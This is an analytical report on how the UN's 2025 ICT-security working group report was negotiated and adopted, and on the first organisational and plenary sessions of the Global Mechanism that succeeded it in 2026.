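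Gafoor very probably restored the topics in paragraph 42 on the last night. On Thursday morning Egypt objected that Rev.2 no longer recorded discussions on state responsibility, due diligence, humanitarian law and possible binding obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. That afternoon Switzerland complained that the draft listed none of the topics discussed in depth over the past five years, and proposed a list that included human rights law. The adopted paragraph lists sovereignty, state responsibility, due diligence and humanitarian law, and refers to the proposals in paragraph 43, which cover binding obligations. Gafoor's covering letter mentioned only "some adjustments", but he seems to have met Egypt's complaint in full and Switzerland's except on human rights law. He included humanitarian law against the wishes of the Nicaragua-led group, and the words "without prejudice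 to their positions" probably made that easier for its members to accept.

### Why the group on law disappeared

Gafoor had considered five thematic groups but reduced them to three by the zero draft: one on resilience, critical infrastructure and cooperation against threats, one on how international law applies, and one on capacity-building. France proposed three different groups, on the resilience of states, cooperation against ICT threats, and peace and stability. Each would have drawn on all five pillars, so legal questions would have come up alongside practical ones rather than in a group of their own. The United States, Australia, Japan, Canada, South Korea and several European states favored this plan.

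The United States opposed a group on law because some states had already said they would use it to advance new binding obligations. Its concern had some basis. Zimbabwe told the meeting that the group could help to elaborate a comprehensive legal instrument, and CADE points out that Rev.1 tied the group's work to a part of Annex C that allows states to consider such obligations. Egypt replied that nobody should prejudge the discussions, since any recommendation would remain a draft until states adopted it by consensus. The consensus rule would have let the United States block an unwanted treaty, but it does less to address the concern that treaty supporters would gain a permanent platform to press their case.

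The EU argued that the five pillars depend on one another and that discussing law in isolation would produce incoherent results. Global Partners Digital reports that European states also worried about a treaty, which may have been another reason for their position. China thought the group would upset the balance between norms and law. The treaty dispute does not explain China's objection well, because China and Russia both wanted new binding rules, yet Russia regretted the group's removal.

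African and Arab states wanted the group for their own reasons. The African Group saw it as a way to protect sovereignty and non-interference, and feared losing more than four years of discussion. The Arab Group cited events in the Middle East and states' right to defend their territory against cyberattacks. It wanted an independent group that would not commit anyone to a particular result. Egypt suspected some governments of wanting to preserve ambiguity in the law. It also argued that countries without "reservoirs of guidance, consultants, advisors" would be at a disadvantage in a group that tried to cover everything at once. Brazil added that it would be hard to bring legal experts to meetings where law was only a small part of the agenda.

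After Gafoor dropped the group in Rev.2, Egypt proposed renaming it as a follow-up to the report's sections on norms and law. This would have avoided the disputed title, but Gafoor did not accept the proposal. Of the two groups that remained, one addresses "specific challenges" in ICT security and the other aims to accelerate capacity-building. Both draw on all five pillars, as France had wanted.

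Malaysia asked on Thursday what the specific challenges were and who would choose them. Gafoor replied that states could bring their own challenges to the Global Mechanism's organisational session. States can therefore raise international law in the group on specific challenges, but it will have to share time with every other subject. The states led by Nicaragua had found this group's scope so unclear that they wanted to create only the capacity-building group and postpone any others until March 2026.

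### How the Global Mechanism is meant to work

Annex I sets out the working method, adding to what states had agreed in Annex C. The Global Mechanism meets twice a year, for one week of thematic groups and one week of plenary. The plenary follows the five pillars, while the groups are meant for more detailed and practical work. (Earlier drafts had promised each group only "at least one day per year".)

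A group's meeting could begin with briefings from experts, chosen by the organisers from a pool nominated by states. Delegates would then discuss specific issues from a rotating agenda, using the chair's prepared questions, and could finish with updates and draft recommendations. The facilitators who lead the group report to the plenary and may send it draft recommendations after consulting states. Only the plenary can adopt them, by consensus. The zero draft also required consensus within the group. The final text does not, so a proposal can reach the plenary even if some members of the group dislike it. Annex I does not specify who appoints the facilitators. Rev.2 had dropped a passage on their selection that Malaysia had found useful.

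Delegates can join the groups online, and the UN broadcasts the meetings, but hybrid meetings count as informal under UN practice. Mexico, speaking for several Latin American countries, feared that the UN would then not have to plan for interpretation into all its official languages. It asked for a guarantee, which the adopted text does not contain. Mexico also asked that the capacity-building group not limit itself to "delivery", since countries also need help identifying and planning what they require. The word "delivery" appeared in the group's description in Rev.2 but not in the adopted version.

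States can also set up ad hoc groups for a fixed period or hold roundtables on particular topics. Thailand, South Africa and Colombia liked this flexibility, while Australia thought that extra groups would burden small delegations. Iran wanted the text to state that only consensus could create the groups, and Annex I requires this indirectly by referring to the decision rules in Annex C. Supporters of a group on law could therefore propose one again at any time, but the states that opposed it in July could still block it.

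The two main groups continue until the first review conference, at the end of a five-year cycle. That conference decides the number and scope of groups for the following four years. Rev.1 would have let any delegation request a review after two years, but the final report omits this option. Global Partners Digital worried that so many kinds of meeting would lead to duplication and overload governments with few staff. In Annex I, states agreed to "avoid duplicative discussions", but this will be difficult for a group that draws on all five pillars, because the plenary covers the same five.

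### Outside organisations and the name

Since 2022, outside organisations, which UN texts call stakeholders, had taken part under rules that admitted those with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council. Others could attend only if no state objected, and an objecting state did not have to give reasons.

A paper coordinated by Chile and Canada and backed by 42 states would have required a state to explain in writing each objection to an organisation's participation. The UN Secretariat would have published the objections and reasons. If attempts at consensus failed, the plenary could have admitted the organisation by majority vote. The paper also proposed letting stakeholders speak in the thematic groups and take part remotely.

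Russia and China opposed these changes, and the African and Arab groups also preferred the existing rule. Egypt thought that extra consultations would burden the chair without resolving disputes. China argued that states had agreed the eleven norms without any such organisations present, and alleged that some of them served foreign governments. It also insisted that a state should not have to join consultations after objecting.

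Gafoor's compromise keeps the objection rule and adds a procedure. The objecting state informs the chair and may give a general reason, which the chair passes on to all states. The chair then consults informally for up to three months and reports to the next plenary, where states can discuss the case. The plenary can admit the organisation by consensus. Otherwise the organisation stays out while the chair continues consulting.

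Global Partners Digital concluded that the veto remained "largely untouched" and that only the timetable had improved. This fairly describes states' power, since one state can still exclude an organisation indefinitely without explaining why. But it overlooks the practical gain of accreditation that lasts for a five-year cycle, whereas the working group had approved lists of organisations session by session.

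Accredited stakeholders can speak in dedicated sessions and, if time and the chair allow, after states in the plenary. Their contributions must be technical and "apolitical", which could be awkward for an organisation that wants to criticise a government's conduct. It is less clear whether stakeholders can take part in the thematic groups. The descriptions of these groups include "other stakeholders" among the participants, but the accreditation rules cover only plenary sessions and review conferences. The Nicaragua-led group, which had called the participation of non-governmental organisations in the thematic groups unacceptable, can cite this omission.

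The body's name also caused a late dispute. France wanted it to include advancing responsible state behaviour, the language of the existing framework. Russia and Iran wanted "security of and in the use of" ICTs, from the working group's own title. The full name combines "developments in the field of ICTs in the context of international security" with "advancing responsible State behaviour in the use of ICTs". The Stimson Center calls this a literal merger of French and Russian suggestions, but it omits the phrase that Russia and Iran had insisted on. The first half closely follows the title of the General Assembly's agenda item, which all sides had used for years.

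## What states and observers said, and what followed

Delegations spent the rest of that Friday morning thanking Gafoor and putting on record what they disliked in the text they had just adopted. They had another three weeks to submit written statements, which the Secretariat published unedited and in their original languages in an August 2025 compendium. It contains 18 entries from states and groups and one from the European Union.

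In an explanation of position, a government tells the others how it interprets a passage. It can also dissociate itself from a passage, meaning that it does not accept it. Neither step changes the report or breaks consensus. The report is not a treaty, so there is no legal duty to opt out of. In later negotiations, the government can cite its statement if someone proposes the passage as agreed language. Explanations also make consensus easier, because a state can let a paragraph through and reject it soon afterward.

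Some governments made criticisms in writing that they had not made aloud. Brazil told the meeting only that it had wanted more ambition, particularly on international law. In the UN General Assembly's compendium, it also regretted the loss of the thematic group on law and the weak rules for outside organisations. Russia complained in its written text that the United States, as host country, had kept Russian experts out of the talks. That complaint does not appear in the transcript of its speech.

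### What governments put on record

The United States was the only state in the compendium to dissociate itself from particular paragraphs: 9, 12, 28 and 53(a). It objected to their references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It called the goals "a program of soft global governance" at odds with US sovereignty. It was fairly content with the rest of the report, and welcomed the single successor body, the thematic group on capacity-building and the mention of humanitarian law.

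Argentina had similar concerns but did not reject any paragraph. It stated that it understands "gender" as the two sexes, male and female, and that the development goals are not binding. Fiji, speaking for more than 30 states, welcomed the references to gender. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *The OEWG on ICTs 2021-2025* (2025), Australia had counted that week's interventions and found that women made 53 per cent of them, up from about a third when the group began.

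Russia addressed the larger question of the successor body's purpose. It called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to ICTs unacceptable and repeated its call for a universal convention. It cited the new UN convention against cybercrime as evidence that existing law falls short. That convention shows that states can agree on a treaty when enough of them want one, but not that the UN Charter fails to cover attacks by one state on another, which is the point in dispute.

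Russia also said that states had already agreed that the Global Mechanism would work on new legally binding norms. Portugal told the same meeting that the mandate was for dialogue "focused on the implementation" of existing norms, and hoped this would lead to a voluntary system in which all states report on their compliance. The two statements went further than the text, which allows for both aims but does not promise new binding rules. Israel said in writing that states must agree on how existing law applies before adopting any new rules, and that they need no new binding instrument at present.

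The Nicaragua-led group complained of an "overall misbalance" between carrying out existing norms and developing new ones. Its joint statement does not mention humanitarian law, probably because the eleven members did not agree about it. Cuba and Nicaragua, speaking individually, rejected any attempt to force that law on cyberspace. Niger, which had signed the joint statement, asked for deeper study of how the principles of distinction and proportionality apply to cyber operations, and for practical guidance on attributing attacks.

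Many of the states that accept that humanitarian law applies in this field were unhappy with how little the report contained on law. Australia called the law section and the rules on outside organisations its two "major disappointments". The EU regretted that the report did not properly reflect the voluntary checklist or the cross-regional work on law. Canada "profoundly" regretted that the report failed to capture a convergence that had become "clear in the room". The states that had sponsored joint papers had converged, but Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua spoke against parts of their position that same morning, so a consensus report could hardly have presented it as everyone's view. Switzerland also wanted more, though it welcomed the added references to humanitarian law, state responsibility and due diligence as a basis for later talks.

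The Arab Group, which objected mainly to the loss of the thematic group on law, said in writing that it would seek its amendments to the annex at the review conference and ask the chair of the new body for a roundtable on international law. It also stated, mistakenly, that the cuts had removed principles such as sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force. States reaffirmed all three in the adopted text. Egypt, which shared the group's disappointment, added that its interest in discussing respect for international law did not signal a settled preference or rule out discussing a legally binding instrument.

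The Arab Group said that without a UN mechanism and predictable funding, talk of helping developing countries did not amount to a real political commitment. Egypt said the new body's credibility depended on prompt progress on this issue.

Iran and Israel both defended the consensus rule in their statements. Iran called any reading of the rules that departed from consensus "not acceptable", and Israel wanted the rule to cover procedure as well as substance. Each can expect to be outvoted on some subjects in the General Assembly, so both have good reason to want a veto. Requiring consensus on procedure lets a single state hold up an agenda or an appointment, as happened in the new body's first week.

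Several important delegations are missing from the compendium. China spoke warmly on the day and entered no reservation of its own, though it had joined the Nicaragua-led statement. It called the adoption a "stress test" that the UN process had passed, and warned that without multilateral rules most countries would end up on the menu instead of at the table. The United Kingdom welcomed the result. France called it historic and quoted Henri Verdier, one of its ambassadors, as saying that the real goal was to strengthen collective cybersecurity, not to create another UN mechanism. The African Group had given its views through Nigeria on Thursday, before the report was adopted without a vote, and Algeria repeated its concerns about law and capacity-building on Friday.

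Ghana would have liked the text to explain more about how the thematic groups would work, but the point drew little attention at the time.

### Verdicts from outside

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the group's achievements showed that "collective action is still possible" even in the most challenging security environment, according to IISD, a sustainable-development research institute. His comment is more about diplomacy than security, because it rests on governments having reached agreement, and they could have earned the same praise for a much weaker text.

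Global Partners Digital described the report's contents as a lowest common denominator. That fits the many recommendations that only call for states to keep talking. It fits the new institution less well, because a permanent body with a fixed calendar and a group devoted to capacity-building was more than some governments had wanted at the start.

The Stimson Center argued that people should judge the process as well as the text. Switzerland similarly acknowledged that the group had made no breakthrough on the most contentious issues, but credited it with keeping governments in dialogue and building capacity. Accounts from two Pacific states give this argument some support. Fiji said that it had begun the process with one delegate and ended with four who had travelled from home, and Tonga said that the talks had led Pacific states to form common positions. But this standard is easy to meet,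 since participants learn something from almost any long negotiation. A more demanding test is whether states can reach decisions in the permanent body that they could not reach in the temporary ones.

MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, argued in *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* that the body's meetings on specific issues and its five-yearly review conference would be crucial for dealing with new threats, including the use of AI to make malware and deepfakes. The meetings may help, but AI changes within months, so a review every five years is very slow.

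### The General Assembly's endorsement

The working group could design the Global Mechanism but needed the General Assembly to establish it. Before closing the July session, Gafoor asked states to pass one short procedural resolution without using it to reopen the report. He also asked them to avoid rival texts on ICT security, which had divided the Assembly in 2018 and 2022.

He presented the draft to the First Committee on 27 October 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. The committee adopted it without a vote, as it did with only 14 of its 63 texts that session, according to the United Nations account. The full General Assembly also adopted it without a vote on 1 December 2025, as resolution 80/16, *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025).

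Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Israel and the United States explained their positions in the committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The American statement was the most consequential. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States joined consensus but "reiterated" its dissociation from five paragraphs, although it had named only four in July. The added paragraph was 43(d), in the section on law. The United States gave no reason for adding it beyond its general objection to gender and the development goals.

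The United States also set two conditions that affect developing countries more directly. It said that the Global Mechanism must not add "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget, and that the UN has no operational role in capacity-building beyond facilitating voluntary mechanisms. Under the consensus rule, a large UN-run programme is very unlikely while the United States holds this position.

### A slow start in March 2026

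States met their March 2026 deadline for the first meeting with an organisational session on 30 and 31 March. They elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, to chair the Global Mechanism for 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. They also confirmed that the Assembly's rules of procedure would apply, with the understanding that every decision requires consensus, as Iran and Israel had both asked.

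The session ended without agreement on an agenda for the July plenary, and nobody had been appointed to lead the thematic groups. The machine-written summary in Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to match the agreed mandate more precisely. Other delegations supported López's version, which was based on the five pillars. The wording of an agenda can decide which proposals a delegation may raise, so this dispute continued the old one about implementation and new rules.

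López spent the spring consulting the states concerned. She then proposed a single agenda for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries, and the meeting adopted it without objection on 20 July. The item on substance cites the five pillars and the mandate documents, including a specific paragraph, so each side probably got what it needed. She also confirmed four co-facilitators for the two thematic groups. The dispute had lasted almost four months and left the groups with less time to prepare.

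States first used the new procedure for outside organisations in the same months. Organisations applied in April, and eight states objected by the 20 May deadline. According to the opening transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), López sent all members the information she had received about the objections, consulted each of the eight governments, and invited them to speak with the organisations they had blocked. All eight held to their objections. The new procedure gave states more information about objections than they had under the working group, but it led to no further admissions, as critics of the compromise had expected.

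### The first plenary, July 2026

The first substantive plenary ran from 20 to 24 July in New York. Delegations made 324 statements, exactly half of them by women. They discussed the pillars in turn and held a dialogue with outside organisations on the Wednesday, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR drafted the summaries with AI and then checked them.

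Accounts published afterwards show how differently governments still see the body. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information-security association, stresses the Russian delegation's call for legally binding agreements and an improved contact directory. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, describes a push for concrete action against threats such as attacks on hospitals. It also shortens the body's name to the "Global Mechanism on Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace", keeping only the half that France had proposed.

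The war in Ukraine came up briefly on the last day, when Russia used its right of reply to condemn Italy's accusations about attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. Russia also accused some delegations of having come "to settle political scores". Ukraine answered that it was defending itself under the UN Charter and that states attribute attacks publicly to protest against harmful conduct.

AI came up throughout but did not become a separate item. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, listed its impact among the subjects states had to address, and López mentioned it in her opening remarks as part of a changing threat landscape. Thailand wanted the capacity-building group to prioritize AI and security, along with quantum-resistant encryption. Interpol described a project to help countries prepare for criminal uses of AI. The group on specific challenges covers emerging threats and the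 impact of technological developments, a subject broad enough to include AI, but López did not mention AI when she set out her plans for the rest of the year.

Any decision on AI would also need the agreement of the United States. In the same First Committee statement in which it accepted the Global Mechanism, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It was explaining its vote against a resolution on military AI, so it did not rule out discussing AI as a cyber threat. But the wording is broad enough to make even a modest common recommendation difficult.

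### The portal, the fund and the checklist

The capacity-building portal had advanced furthest of the 2025 report's practical projects by July, and it was still under development. The Secretariat was supposed to report on it before the plenary and did so on the final morning. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, India had pledged money to build and maintain the portal, and the Secretariat said this support allowed the work to proceed despite the UN's cash shortage. India had told the adoption meeting a year earlier that it would provide "any support necessary".

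Kuwait offered to connect its own digital tool for implementing the norms to the portal. It also proposed a collection of hypothetical scenarios in which states could voluntarily set out which rules of international law they thought applied and which facts mattered. Nobody would rule on who was right. The answers could reveal whether two governments disagree about the law or have merely assumed different facts, which general statements in a plenary rarely show. Thailand wanted the capacity-building group to cover assistance with international law. States had failed to agree on a group for legal questions, so these may return through training.

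The Secretariat gave no update on the voluntary fund or the checklist. States had agreed only to keep discussing the fund, although Niger had listed it among the report's advances in 2025 and Zimbabwe now welcomed its "operationalization". The Dominican Republic more carefully described what "any voluntary fund" should include. In the meantime, individual governments were paying for programmes themselves. Saudi Arabia had launched training for delegates together with the UN's disarmament office, and six Western governments were funding the fellowship for women. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, told the meeting that money for this kind of work usually comes in short project cycles, with different reporting rules for each donor, which makes lasting improvements hard to achieve.

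After the plenary, the European research project EU Cyber Direct wrote in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* that expectations for the body covered the full range from low to high. The thematic groups will provide the first real evidence of which expectations are right, because they are the main feature that the Global Mechanism's predecessors lacked. López told delegates that the groups had no template to copy. She promised a draft plan for them towards the end of August and asked states not to turn consensus into "an endless negotiation over every word". She was still consulting on how the groups would send their results to the 2027 plenary. Because these arrangements were still unsettled, Ghana's 2025 request for more detail looks well founded.

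She did not mention the roundtable on law that the Arab Group had requested. The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so as of 5 December they have produced no recommendations.
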